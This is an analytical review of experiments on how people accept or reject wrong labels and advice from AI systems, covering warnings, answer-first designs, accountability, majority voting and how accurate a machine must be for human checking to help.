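Beck and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the requirement reduced engagement. The accuracy figures make that doubtful, since people who had stopped reading the tables should have become less accurate. Workers may instead have needed to be surer of an error before reporting it. Some may have noticed a wrong value and decided that correcting it wasn't worth the typing. Others may have looked for the right value, found that it matched the AI's, and changed their minds.

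The response times don't suggest that most people were rushing either. Workers spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the others. Average times were about the same for wrong values (54 seconds) and right ones (55 seconds), and for incorrect and correct judgments. A minority could still have clicked straight through, which these averages wouldn't show. In the statistical model, people who took longer missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct values.

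The bonus had no consistent effect, but it was a weak test of whether people would check more carefully for money. A one-in-ten chance of £0.75 was worth 7.5p to the average worker, about 4% of the basic fee. Workers who were already trying hard may also have had little room to improve, especially on errors they could spot only if they knew the rules.

### People who like AI miss more of its errors

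In Beck and colleagues' study, 1,230 of the 2,784 workers had answered a survey about AI and automation a week before the task. Those with more favourable attitudes accepted more of the AI's wrong values and were less accurate. Vicente and Matute had also found that people who followed the AI's labels thought better of it, but they measured those opinions only after the task. Beck and colleagues' workers reported their attitudes beforehand, so accepting the AI's values can't have produced those attitudes.

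This supports informational influence, though it doesn't prove that trust caused the errors. People who distrust AI may differ in other ways, such as how carefully they read. The sceptics also rejected more correct values, so they did better partly because they were readier to say "incorrect" in general, which was the right answer for four of the seven scored tables.

Sceptics' readiness to reject labels could do more harm than good in ordinary work, where most labels are correct. For example, if sceptics catch 10 percentage points more of the wrong labels but also reject 5 points more of the correct ones, their overall accuracy is about 3.6 points higher than other people's when four in seven labels are wrong. It is about 4.3 points lower when only 5% are wrong.

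Workers' responses to the AI's first three values gave less support to informational influence. Someone who treats an AI's answers as evidence should trust it less after seeing three errors in a row, but workers accepted later errors about equally often whether the first three values were right or wrong. Some may not have noticed the early errors. Others may have judged each table separately, as Beck and colleagues suggest, or had opinions of AI that three examples couldn't change.

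### When someone can see who relies on the AI

In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), the economist David Almog tested how an observer affects image classification. Almog recruited 220 people through Prolific to sort 50 blurred photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. They answered first, then saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it. Almog truthfully told them that the AI was right 85% of the time.

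Everyone had to join a short video call afterwards to learn whether they had won a $5 bonus, which depended on whether their final answer in one randomly chosen round was correct. Half were also told that the researcher would use the call to review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare it with the average.

The field experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* used the same task with 449 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work. They earned $10 and could be invited back at double the rate, depending partly on a human-resources specialist's recommendation. The specialist saw every worker's final accuracy and, for a randomly chosen two-thirds of them, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

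| Measure | Prolific: not reviewed | Prolific: reviewed | Upwork: hidden | Upwork: visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 46.8% | 47.3% | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Switched to the AI, all rounds | 44.0% | 39.5% | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched when the AI disagreed | 78.7% | 71.8% | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Final answer correct | 80.9% | 78.2% | 79.1% | 76.4% |

In both experiments, people followed the AI less and were less accurate when someone would see how much they relied on it. Most of the AI's advice was good, so the switching rates don't measure how often people follow clearly wrong labels. The blurred images were also hard enough that people should usually have deferred to the AI.

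Upwork workers whose reliance on the AI was visible didn't become better at choosing which advice to reject. Almog simulated reversing a random 14% of the switches made by workers whose reliance was hidden. This reduced their average gain from the AI from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost exactly the 20.3-point gain in the visible group. If people also rejected wrong recommendations this indiscriminately, visibility would cut a following rate of 20% to about 17%.

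Upwork workers seemed to fear that relying on the AI would make them look unsure of themselves. Near the end of the job, they chose one quality for the employer to praise in public feedback. When only their accuracy had been visible, 11.9% chose confidence in their own judgement, compared with 25.8% of those who expected the feedback to mention their AI use. But the instructions had also told the second group that heavy reliance on the AI might worry future employers, which could have prompted the choice.

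Almog also asked 93 returning workers to rate other workers based on their accuracy and AI use, and paid the raters more if they were matched with an accurate worker. They marked workers down for using the AI. *Barriers to AI Adoption* reports a statistically clear effect of AI use on the scores of 70 raters, 69 of whom penalized it. All the raters came from the groups whose own AI use had been visible, so they may already have come to think that using AI counted against people.

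### Pressure to agree and pressure to disagree

Almog's results seem to conflict with Liel and Zalmanson's account of normative pressure. Workers in Liel and Zalmanson's study felt uncomfortable disagreeing with an AI, while those in Almog's became less willing to agree with one. Both findings can be true if people respond to what they think whoever is observing them wants.

In Liel and Zalmanson's research, workers conformed more when the AI seemed able to reward or penalize them for following its advice. Almog's Upwork workers were thinking about a person who might judge them for relying on an AI too much. If normative influence means meeting another's expectations, it encourages agreement with the AI in the first situation and discourages it in the second. Almog tried to ease one group's worries by telling them that the HR specialist had been assured of their good track records, but they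 relied on the AI just as little as the other group whose AI use was visible. Workers often explained that the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

The order of the task may matter too. Almog's workers answered first, so following the AI meant visibly changing their answer. When the label appears with the picture, a worker who agrees with it could have seen the same thing, and only disagreement stands out. An observer might therefore discourage workers from following the AI when they answer first, but encourage it when the label appears with the picture.

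In both of Almog's experiments, most of the switching remained when people knew that someone would see it. Concern about how they looked changed their behaviour only slightly. On Prolific, acting on that concern lowered accuracy by 2.7 points, which reduced the chance of a $5 bonus and cost the average person only about 14 cents.

The Prolific experiment also shows why the source of people's discomfort matters. Before the call, 42 of the 110 people who expected a review said they felt uncomfortable about it, compared with 27 of 110 in the other group. They felt uneasy about being seen to agree with the AI, or perhaps just about having their work discussed. A general question about discomfort couldn't distinguish either feeling from unease about contradicting a machine.

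### Are online workers just not paying attention?

Online workers who answer carelessly whatever the task may accept any label, but they can explain only part of the errors in Vicente and Matute's second experiment. People without labels got 6% of the key images wrong. Someone who guesses between two answers is wrong half the time, so at most about 12% of that group could have been guessing throughout. Random assignment should put about the same share of guessers in the group with labels. Even if they all copied every label, they would account for only about 12 percentage points of that group's 35% error rate.

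But this calculation assumes that people are equally careless with and without a label. A label lets them get most answers right by copying, whereas without one they have to look at the picture to do better than chance. The label may therefore make some people inattentive who would otherwise have worked properly. If an unaided group is accurate, we can conclude that people are able and willing to do the task, but not that those shown a label looked just as carefully.

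The evidence is mixed on whether people look less at an image when they are given advice about it. Readers of mammograms looked less at cancers that the AI had missed, but labels didn't clearly reduce attention in the face-matching experiment. Many of Vicente and Matute's participants noticed the AI's errors, and some kept making the same errors after the labels were gone. This suggests that at least some of the people who followed the AI had looked at the pictures.

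Ordinary attention checks can't show why people accept wrong labels. A typical check is an instruction to choose a particular answer, and someone who reads instructions carefully can pass it while copying all of the algorithm's labels. Researchers could use an obviously wrong label as the check instead, but excluding everyone who accepted it would remove the people they want to study.

A surprise question could help show why someone accepted a wrong label. After a person accepts "cat" for a picture of a dog, the experimenter could remove the picture and the label, promise that the next answer won't affect their pay or be seen by anyone they know, and ask what animal was in the picture. A person who says "dog" saw the dog and accepted the label anyway. Someone who can't describe the animal probably didn't look. An answer of "cat" is harder to interpret, because the person might believe the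 label or only remember it, but asking about the animal's ears or the background could help distinguish these cases.

### Pay, rejection and workers' own AI tools

Workers in Beck and colleagues' study had an incentive to hurry. Their average times add up to about nine minutes for the ten tables, so they earned roughly £13 an hour, not counting time spent on instructions. Someone who clicked "correct" after ten seconds on each table would have earned £70 an hour. The average times show that most of the work wasn't done that way, and the large differences in accuracy between tables also suggest that workers were reading them.

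Higher pay doesn't reliably solve the problem. Beck and colleagues cite one study suggesting that performance-based pay makes crowdworkers more engaged and two that found no effect. They also note that higher fixed fees haven't consistently improved labels. Almog's Prolific participants earned an average of $11.20 for a half-hour task, well above the platform's $4 minimum, and still gave up some accuracy to avoid looking dependent on the AI. None of these studies varied pay on easy pictures, so they don't show whether pay changes how often people follow clearly wrong labels.

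Fear of having their work rejected could lead workers either to accept a wrong AI label or to override it. A worker who thinks the requester will score answers against the AI's labels has a reason to accept the label, while one who suspects that an absurd label is a trap for careless workers may override it. The typical worker in Beck and colleagues' study had completed 523 earlier tasks on Prolific, enough to have formed some idea of what requesters check.

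Almog's experiments offer some reassurance about who is doing the work. All but eight of the 220 Prolific participants joined the video call, so nearly all the answers came from accounts with a real person behind them. But the call was a condition of taking part, and it probably put off people who had something to hide. On Upwork, Almog hired only workers with experience in fields such as data annotation, and 81% had already earned more than $100 on the platform.

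Real participants can still hand the work to an AI tool. If those in the unaided group did this on easy pictures, the tool would usually be right, and the group's low error rate would overstate how well people do alone. In the group shown wrong labels, the tool would often contradict the label, so participants would follow it less often. Researchers would then mistake a comparison of two machines for a measure of how people respond to algorithmic advice.

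## What makes people reject wrong advice more often?

A remedy that makes people reject more wrong labels may also make them reject more right ones, as the sceptics among Beck and colleagues' workers did. If w is the share of advice that is wrong, the net effect is:

- change in accuracy = w × (fall in errors on wrong advice) − (1 − w) × (rise in errors on right advice)

When 5% of labels are wrong, a one-point rise in people's error rate on correct labels cancels out a 19-point drop in their error rate on wrong ones. On easy pictures the rise should be small, because people who look properly will agree with a correct label anyway.

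### Warnings about the AI's errors

Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments in 2026, using their tissue-sample task. As before, the simulated AI mislabelled every sample of one mix, and participants later worked without it.

In Experiment 1, 175 students read that the AI offered recommendations to help doctors. One group also read that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, and another that 80% were correct. The true figures were 17% and 83%.

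In Experiments 2 and 3, Prolific workers read that AI recommendations can help reduce human error. The warned groups also read that AI systems can be biased or make wrong recommendations. Experiment 3 included a group that read the warning but never saw any labels.

The table gives error rates on the mix that the AI mislabelled, with the AI on and then off. The last column shows the downside of the warning on the mirror-image mix, which has the same 60/40 split with the colours reversed and which the AI labelled correctly.

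| Experiment | Group | Wrong label shown | AI off | Right label shown (mirror-image mix) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| 1 | Told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| 1 | No figure | 29% | 19% | 5% |
| 2 | Warned | 17% | 14% | 6% |
| 2 | Not warned | 30% | 28% | 6% |
| 3 | Warned | 32% | 15% | 5% |
| 3 | Not warned | 35% | 24% | 3% |
| 3 | Never saw labels | 4% | 6% | 13% (no label) |

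The Experiment 2 figures are averages of two subgroups, one that saw diseased samples labelled healthy and one that saw the reverse. The direction of the error made no reliable difference in Experiments 2 and 3.

In the second block of Experiment 1, which covered the last five of the ten wrongly labelled samples, the "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors than the group given no figure (p = 0.022). Students given no figure followed more wrong labels in that block than in the first, while the other two groups stayed fairly steady. The groups didn't differ reliably in the first block or after the AI was turned off.

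Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the error rate works better than stressing the accuracy rate, but their direct comparison doesn't support this. In the second block, the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups were statistically indistinguishable (p = 0.997). Over all ten samples they differed by 7 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −5 to 19. Kim and Song, in an earlier study that Vicente and Matute cite, found that either figure made people less likely to accept an AI's recommendations, with no difference between the two. It is safer to conclude that giving students the error rate helped, and that the wording may or may not matter.

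The general warning in Experiment 2 had a clearer effect. Warned workers made fewer errors across the whole task (p = 0.005), and they were just as accurate as unwarned workers on the mirror-image samples. Afterwards, 93% of warned workers said they had noticed AI errors, compared with 82% of unwarned workers.

Experiment 3 used the same warning, but warned workers followed 32% of wrong labels, close to the 35% in the unwarned group. The gap was larger after the AI was turned off, when warned workers got 15% wrong and unwarned workers 24%. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning had a limited effect on whether workers followed wrong labels but reduced the AI's influence after it was turned off. They note that only the unwarned group still differed significantly at that point from the group without labels.

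That comparison is indirect, and the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other in any block. It also isn't clear that the warned group had recovered. The difference between its 15% and the unaided group's 6% had a t value of 2.08, which would ordinarily be just significant, but correcting for multiple comparisons raised the p value to 0.485. People who had seen labels also still put more of the ambiguous half-and-half samples in the category that the AI had wrongly favoured.

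Combining Experiments 2 and 3 gives a better estimate than either alone. The combined estimate, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, is that the warning lowered the following rate by about 9 points (95% interval 1 to 16) and errors after the AI was switched off by about 12 points (5 to 18). The warning therefore probably reduces both, though the evidence is firmer for the later errors. Workers may have accepted the AI's labels while it was on, but the warning may have made them slower to learn a rule from those labels. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

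A warning takes a few seconds to read, and here it didn't lead people to reject more correct labels. It might in other settings. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which an explicit warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

### Instructions to be sceptical, and early mistakes

A stronger instruction had less effect on harder images. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had 131 people classify 216 images twice, first alone and then, at least a day later, with labels from a simulated AI. Some people sorted abstract shapes by rules they had to work out, and others judged whether images were real or AI-generated.

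All participants read that the AI was good but made some errors. Half also read that its errors could be obvious to humans, that human intuition was a useful guide, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The warned group's final answers matched 44% of wrong labels and 85% of right labels, compared with 46% and 86% in the other group. A more detailed analysis suggested that the warned group benefited slightly less from right labels and was not clearly better protected against wrong ones.

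People labelled only about two-thirds of these difficult images correctly on their own, so many of the answers that matched the AI's wrong labels would have been the same without its advice. Both groups also knew that the AI made errors. The experiment therefore tested whether encouraging scepticism had any effect beyond that of an ordinary disclaimer, and there is little sign that it did.

Peters and Scharlau also tested whether people learn from seeing an AI fail. Its labels were right about 90% of the time for 72 images, became steadily worse over the next 72 until fewer than half were right, and then returned to 90%. People's ability to tell the categories apart fell from a sensitivity of 2.0 to about 1.35 while the labels were bad, then returned to 2.0. They did no better at the end than at the beginning, which suggests that the bad spell didn't teach them to spot wrong labels. But they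 may have become warier of all labels, and gains on wrong ones could have cancelled out losses on right ones.

People might reject wrong advice more often if the AI makes mistakes at the very start. Vicente and Matute cite studies, including one by Nourani and colleagues from 2021, in which people with a bad first impression of an AI followed it less. But in a 2025 study by Beck and colleagues, showing workers three wrong values at the start made no difference. A bad first impression can also make people reject good advice. To guard against this, Almog told participants in advance that the AI might miss images that look easy to humans, so that one odd mistake wouldn't make them stop trusting it.

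### Answering before the advice appears

Asking people for their own answer before showing them the algorithm's seems likely to help, because they can't copy a label they haven't seen. In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported that "cognitive forcing functions", which use this and similar steps to interrupt quick acceptance of advice, can reduce overreliance on AI. Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that such measures have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations in single-decision tasks, but that three of them failed among 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. People also tend to find the most effective ones frustrating or cumbersome, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026).

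*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested an answer-first design with 86 Prolific participants. Each person judged 40 pairs of faces without advice, 40 with an AI's verdict beside the faces, and 40 by answering before any verdict appeared. In the answer-first condition, people saw the verdict only if it contradicted their answer, and they could then switch. The verdicts came from a real face-recognition model that was right on 92.5% of the pairs.

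The published percentages translate into these numbers of errors per 1,000 pairs:

| | Verdict beside the faces | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the 75 pairs the AI got wrong | 21 | 28 |
| Errors on the 925 pairs the AI got right | 56 | 40 |
| All errors | 77 | 68 |

Answering first made people less accurate when the AI was wrong and more accurate when it was right. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference in total errors was not.

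Kokje and colleagues nevertheless report less overreliance in the answer-first condition. People in that condition made 28 errors when the AI was wrong, but 19 of these came from people who had made the AI's mistake on their own and so never saw its verdict. The other nine came from people who switched to the AI's answer, compared with 21 errors when the verdict was beside the faces. These numbers aren't comparable, because the 21 must also include people who would have made the mistake unaided. If the unaided baseline is 19 errors in both conditions, showing the verdict beside the faces added about two errors and the answer-first procedure added nine.

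It isn't clear why the verdict beside the faces did so little harm. Each person saw only three wrong verdicts in each condition, so the comparison is based on about 258 answers per condition.

Answer-first designs may do better on easy pictures, where hardly anyone makes the AI's mistake alone. The result then depends on how often people give up a correct answer. In this experiment, they did so in 16% of the cases where a wrong verdict contradicted them. They also kept 41% of their wrong answers after a correct verdict contradicted them, but on easy pictures they would have few wrong answers to keep.

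### Advice on request

Another way to delay advice is to show it only when someone asks for it. In a separate experiment in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, 80 people saw the AI's verdict automatically on half of 160 face pairs and could reveal it with a keypress on the other half. They revealed it on about 27% of those pairs.

In the published statistical model, a typical person judging a typical pair made errors about 30% of the time when the AI's wrong verdict appeared automatically and 23% when they had to ask for it. When the verdict was right, having to ask raised the error rate from 4.4% to 5.1%. With an AI that is right 92.5% of the time, these differences nearly cancel out, and overall accuracy was about the same. The improvement on wrong verdicts wasn't statistically clear by itself.

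People who asked for a verdict were more likely to agree with it than people who saw it automatically, probably because they asked when they were unsure. A worker who can see that a picture shows a dog has little reason to ask, so giving verdicts only on request could be more useful on easy images. But workers who want to save effort might ask every time, and we can't tell from the face-matching task how common that would be in a long labelling job.

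### Stated accuracy and confidence

If people rely on an AI according to how good they think it is, describing it as less accurate should make them reject more of its mistakes. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) gave 94 students the same face-recognition model with its accuracy shown on screen as 95%, 70% or unknown. Its actual accuracy was about 93% in every case. The students also judged some pairs of faces without the AI.

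The error rates below are again what the published model implies for a typical student and pair.

| Stated accuracy | Errors when the AI was wrong | Errors when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 27% | 5.0% |
| 70% | 21% | 6.0% |
| Unknown | 20% | 5.2% |

Understating the AI's accuracy helped students reject wrong verdicts but also led to other errors. Compared with describing the AI as 95% accurate, describing it as 70% accurate would prevent about five errors per 1,000 pairs and cause about nine. Describing its accuracy as unknown helped students reject wrong verdicts about as much and caused fewer new errors, although students' overall accuracy didn't differ reliably between the three descriptions.

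This result seems to conflict with Vicente and Matute's first experiment, where the group given no accuracy figure followed more wrong labels than any other group. But nothing reminded those students that a figure was missing. Kokje and colleagues' students saw "unknown" on the screen and also worked with AIs that had stated accuracies, which may have led them to treat the missing figure as a reason for caution.

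Unlike a single accuracy figure, a similarity score for each pair of faces might help people decide which verdicts to doubt, because it shows how close the AI's decision was. In another experiment in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, the AI called any pair with a score above 60% a match, so a score of 61% was a very close call. Overall, the 77 participants did no better or worse when they had to request the scores than when they saw them automatically. They asked for scores on 20% of wrong verdicts and 12% of right ones, which suggests they had some ability to sense when the AI was wrong. But when the verdict was right, people who asked for the score made more errors than those who saw it automatically. Three earlier face-matching studies that Kokje and colleagues review also found that similarity scores didn't reduce overreliance on wrong advice.

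### Explanations and highlighted regions

In five studies with 731 participants, described by *AI Watchdog*, explanations of an AI's reasoning reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. This leaves little room for explanations to help with easy pictures, since looking at a photograph of a dog is already about the quickest way to check the label "cat". A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Vicente and Matute, found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. Suresh and colleagues' videos about the model made people agree with it more.

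More detailed displays can raise or lower acceptance of all advice, whether right or wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of presenting an AI's advice, which was right 75% of the time. The richer displays didn't help people tell right advice from wrong. People accepted 67.8% of correct advice with one display and 77.4% with another, but their rejection of wrong advice was lower with the second display, at 35.4% compared with 43.8%. Because most of the advice was right, the second display would still have led to more correct decisions overall, about 67% compared with 62%.

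Highlighting part of an image is a simpler kind of explanation. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) had radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart. The first session had no AI. In the other three, a simulated AI labeled each image normal or abnormal and was wrong on 12 of them, including four cancers that it labeled normal. In the last session, it also drew a box around anything it labeled abnormal.

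Those four cancers were easy to spot, and the five radiologists in the analysis missed only 2.7% of them without the AI. They missed 33% when the AI called the images normal, and 20.7% in the session with boxes. Boxes also helped them catch more of the cancers that the AI correctly flagged.

The evidence for boxes is weak, though. Five radiologists each read four images, giving 20 answers, so the improvement is only two or three fewer missed cancers. The session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already seen every image three times. Since the AI drew no box on images it labeled normal, the boxes can't have pointed to the cancers it missed. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved effort, leaving radiologists more attention for the images without boxes.

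In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, published in 2025, participants interpreted X-rays alone, then saw the AI's verdict and a heatmap colouring the areas that influenced it. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). Answering first and seeing a heatmap didn't prevent harm from wrong advice, but these figures don't show whether the harm would have been greater without them.

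### Feedback

Telling people whether each answer was right could show them which labels to distrust, but it can also teach them to trust the AI. This seems to have happened in Fysh and Bindemann's 2018 experiment, where students got feedback during a run of correct labels and later followed more wrong ones. It is the main feedback experiment that Kokje and colleagues describe in their 2026 review of face-matching research.

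The experiment combined feedback with a run of perfect advice, so it doesn't show that feedback is harmful in general. People could reasonably trust a source that had just been right 140 times in a row. To test whether feedback helps people reject wrong advice, researchers would have to include wrong labels while giving feedback, and compare the people who received it with people who saw the same labels without it. They would also need to count how many right labels each group rejected afterwards.

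### Accountability

Liel and Zalmanson's workers followed fewer wrong labels when they thought their decisions mattered. Making people answerable for their work might therefore help too, but the effect depends on what they think they will have to answer for.

In two sessions without boxes, Bernstein and colleagues told radiologists either that the AI's results would be kept in the patient's file or that they wouldn't be saved. When the results were kept, radiologists wrongly recommended a follow-up scan for 86% of the healthy patients whom the AI had called abnormal, compared with 80.5% when they weren't (p = 0.03). Radiologists also missed more of the four cancers when the results were kept (33% against 26.7%), but that difference could easily be chance. The researchers suggest that people are less willing to contradict an AI if there will be a record of the disagreement.

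The difference in false alarms is about two answers out of 40, and the radiologists knew that no real patient was at risk. These eight images were also hard, since without AI the radiologists recommended unnecessary scans for 51% of them.

Workers in Almog's study rejected more of the AI's advice, both good and bad, when someone would see how often they relied on it. Recording how often people agree with advice seems to make them reject more of it, while recording how often they disagree seems to have the opposite effect. Neither kind of record seems to make them better at judging the advice.

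Holding people responsible for the final label might avoid both problems. For instance, an employer could tell workers that a supervisor will check some of their labels against the pictures without seeing what the AI recommended. Workers would then be neither penalized nor rewarded just for agreeing with the AI. A test of this would need a stronger incentive than Beck and colleagues' small bonus, and would need to measure workers' error rates separately for right and wrong AI labels.

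## How well does a human check on machine labels work?

When people correct a machine's image labels, the number of wrong labels left depends on how often the machine is wrong, how often people accept its wrong labels, and how often they reject its right ones.

### The error rate of checked labels

Let m be the machine's error rate, F the following rate, as before, and R the share of right labels that people reject. For a task with two possible answers:

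- errors after checking = m × F + (1 − m) × R

The first term covers machine errors that people miss, and the second covers errors that people add. In Experiment 2 of Vicente and Matute's 2023 study, the simulated AI got 10 of 60 images wrong, so m was 16.7%. F was 35% and R was close to zero, so about 5.8% of labels were still wrong after the check.

People who worked without labels did better than that. They misclassified 6% of the 40/60 samples, 2% of the 60/40 samples and almost none of the other four mixes, which averages 1.3% over the whole set. The same calculation for all three experiments gives these error rates:

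| Experiment | Machine alone | Machine checked by people | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 3.3% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 16.7% | 5.8% | 1.3% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 9.6% | 2.4% |

In Experiment 2, checking removed 65% of the machine's errors. If the workers had labeled the images without seeing the machine's labels, there would have been less than a quarter as many errors as remained after the check. A company that only compared the labels before and after the check would probably still be pleased with the result.

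In 6,000 images split equally among the mixes, people alone would make 80 errors, 60 of them on the 40/60 samples. With the machine's labels, they would make 350, all on the 40/60 samples. The right labels would prevent 20 errors, and the wrong ones would add 290.

A company might accept some extra errors if machine labels made the work much faster. But properly checking the label on an easy picture takes about as long as labeling it without help, so much of any time saved probably comes from skipping the check.

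### How accurate does the machine have to be?

A better machine would eventually make the checked labels more accurate than unaided work. If U is people's error rate alone over the whole set, the two are equal when:

- m = (U − R) / (F − R)

Based on the figures from Experiment 2, a machine makes people less accurate rather than more accurate if it errs on more than 1.33 / 35, or 3.8%, of images (about one in 26).

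| Machine's error rate | After checking | People alone |
|---|---|---|
| 16.7% | 5.8% | 1.3% |
| 10% | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| 2% | 0.7% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 0.4% | 1.3% |

This assumes that people would still follow 35% of wrong labels if the machine made fewer mistakes. They might follow more, because they would have more reason to trust it. If they followed 60%, the break-even point would be 2.2%. If they followed all of them, the checked labels would be as bad as the machine's own, and the break-even point would be 1.3%, which is the lowest this effect alone could push it.

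People might also reject wrong labels more often on samples clearer than the 40/60 ones. A machine with errors spread over all six mixes could then still help with an accuracy below 96.2%.

If people rejected just 0.5% of right labels, the break-even point would fall from 3.8% to 2.4%. At that rate, checking a machine that mislabeled fewer than about 0.8% of images would add more errors than it removed.

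### Three checkers instead of one

Labelling projects often give each image to several people and keep the majority answer. This works well when people make mistakes independently. If each of three people errs with probability p, the majority is wrong when at least two of them are:

- majority error = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

On the 40/60 samples, one person working without a machine label is wrong 6% of the time, and the majority of three people is wrong 1% of the time. If all three see the same wrong label and each has a 35% chance of following it, the majority is wrong 28% of the time. Adding two checkers therefore cuts the error rate to about a sixth when people work unaided, but only to about four fifths when they see a wrong label. With five checkers seeing the wrong label, the majority would still be wrong 24% of the time.

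Over the whole image set, a majority vote among three people checking the machine labels would lower the error rate after checking from 5.8% to 4.7%. Three people working without the labels would get about 0.2% wrong.

The 28% is also calculated as if every wrongly labelled image were equally misleading. Suppose people follow the wrong label 10% of the time on half of these images and 60% of the time on the other half. The average is still 35%, but the majority is wrong 34% of the time, because voting raises the error rate on images that mislead most people.

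Differences between people can also make checking much less reliable for some batches than for others. In the mixture model fitted earlier to the spread of errors in Experiment 2, 37% of people followed most wrong labels. If a project drew three people at random from this population to check a whole batch, about three in ten trios would include at least two people who follow most wrong labels, and these trios would pass roughly three quarters of the wrong labels. Other batches would have few wrong labels left, so spot checks on a few batches could give a very misleading picture of the rest.

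The majority answer leaves out useful information about whether the checkers agreed. With p at 35%, all three checkers accept only 4% of wrong labels, and they split on 68%. If an expert who never made mistakes settled every split vote, the error rate for the whole set would drop to about 0.7%, and the expert would have to look at about 11% of the images. Real experts make mistakes too, and would need to judge the images without seeing the machine's label.

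### Datasets built from checked labels

Although only 5.8% of the labels in Experiment 2 were wrong, nearly all of the errors were on the 40/60 samples and in the same direction. A model trained on such labels could learn the mistake as if it were a rule, as some of the human participants seem to have done.

Checked labels also make the machine seem more accurate than it is if a company treats them as the truth, because every machine error that workers don't change counts as a correct answer. When R is zero, the apparent error rate is m × (1 − F), which in Experiment 2 would be 10.8% instead of the true 16.7%. Counting the labels that workers changed would give the same underestimate.

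An audit should therefore use people who haven't seen the machine's labels. Hiding the labels from the original workers isn't enough, because people in Experiment 2 kept making the AI's error after the AI was switched off.

In Beck and colleagues' 2025 pre-annotation study, workers checked emissions figures against company tables, a harder job that shows how much R can lower accuracy. They accepted about a third of the wrong values and were right on about 67% of the tables overall. If that accuracy covers all seven scored tables, they must also have rejected about a third of the right values. The check still helped, because four of the seven values were wrong and accepting everything would have been right only 43% of the time.

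If workers behaved the same way with a machine that was wrong 5% of the time, about 33% of their verdicts would be wrong, and the company would make far fewer errors by accepting every value unchecked. R would probably fall, though, because workers who rarely found an error would have less reason to expect one, and some who wrongly rejected a value would notice when they tried to correct it. A check tested on a batch with many planted errors may therefore perform very differently on ordinary work.

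### Do people follow rarer errors more often?

In Vicente and Matute's second and third experiments, which used pictures, people followed 35% of wrong labels when one label in six was wrong and 37% when one in four was. These results give no sign that people follow wrong labels more often when errors are rarer, but the experiments used separate samples and differed in other ways. Each rate is also uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way, so the comparison could miss a sizeable effect.

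Two face-matching experiments suggest the opposite, one by Fysh and Bindemann (with a long run of correct labels) and one by Kokje and colleagues (with a higher stated accuracy), but neither varied the frequency of errors alone. A cleaner test would randomly assign people to see the same few wrong labels among different numbers of correct ones.

Even if people follow a machine's errors more often when those errors are rarer, a more accurate machine usually still leaves fewer errors in the final labels. In Experiment 2, halving the machine's error rate would lower the final error rate unless people began to follow more than 70% of wrong labels. Cutting the machine's error rate below 5.8% would lower the final rate even if people followed every wrong label, as long as they didn't start rejecting correct ones.

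### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that a better AI can lead to worse decisions. In his model, a worker can always find the right answer by making an effort, but does so only when the risk of being wrong otherwise is high enough to justify it. Suppose a worker thinks checking an image is worth the effort only if the machine is wrong more than 5% of the time. If the machine is wrong 6% of the time, the worker checks every image and catches every mistake. If it is wrong 4% of the time, the worker checks nothing and misses every mistake.

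Dell'Acqua tested the idea with 181 professional recruiters, who judged job applications rather than pictures. They decided which applicants were good enough at mathematics to interview for a software job, and he checked their decisions against the applicants' real test scores. He randomly assigned recruiters to one of three AIs or to no AI, told those with an AI how accurate it was, and gave feedback on the first 12 of 44 applications. The figures below are calculated from his regression results and cover the last 32 applications.

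| AI's accuracy | Followed the advice | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 20 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 30 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 19 |
| Nearly perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 19 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent much longer on each application, a statistically clear difference. They were also right slightly more often than those with the 85% AI, but the gap of one percentage point could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Their advantage was borderline significant (p = 0.05 to 0.06) on a ten-point score that also counted their confidence in each decision. HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* calls the results "clear and striking" and says recruiters with the weaker AI outperformed the others, without mentioning this uncertainty.

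The phrase "falling asleep at the wheel" only partly fits how long recruiters spent on each application. Those with the 85% AI spent about as long as those with no AI. The weaker AI seems to have made people work harder than usual, rather than the better one making them careless.

The recruiters also rejected good advice. They were right on about 74% of applications, but would have been right on 85% if they had followed every recommendation. Even if they accepted all 15 of the AI's wrong recommendations in every 100 applications, at least 11 of their roughly 26 errors must have come from rejecting correct ones.

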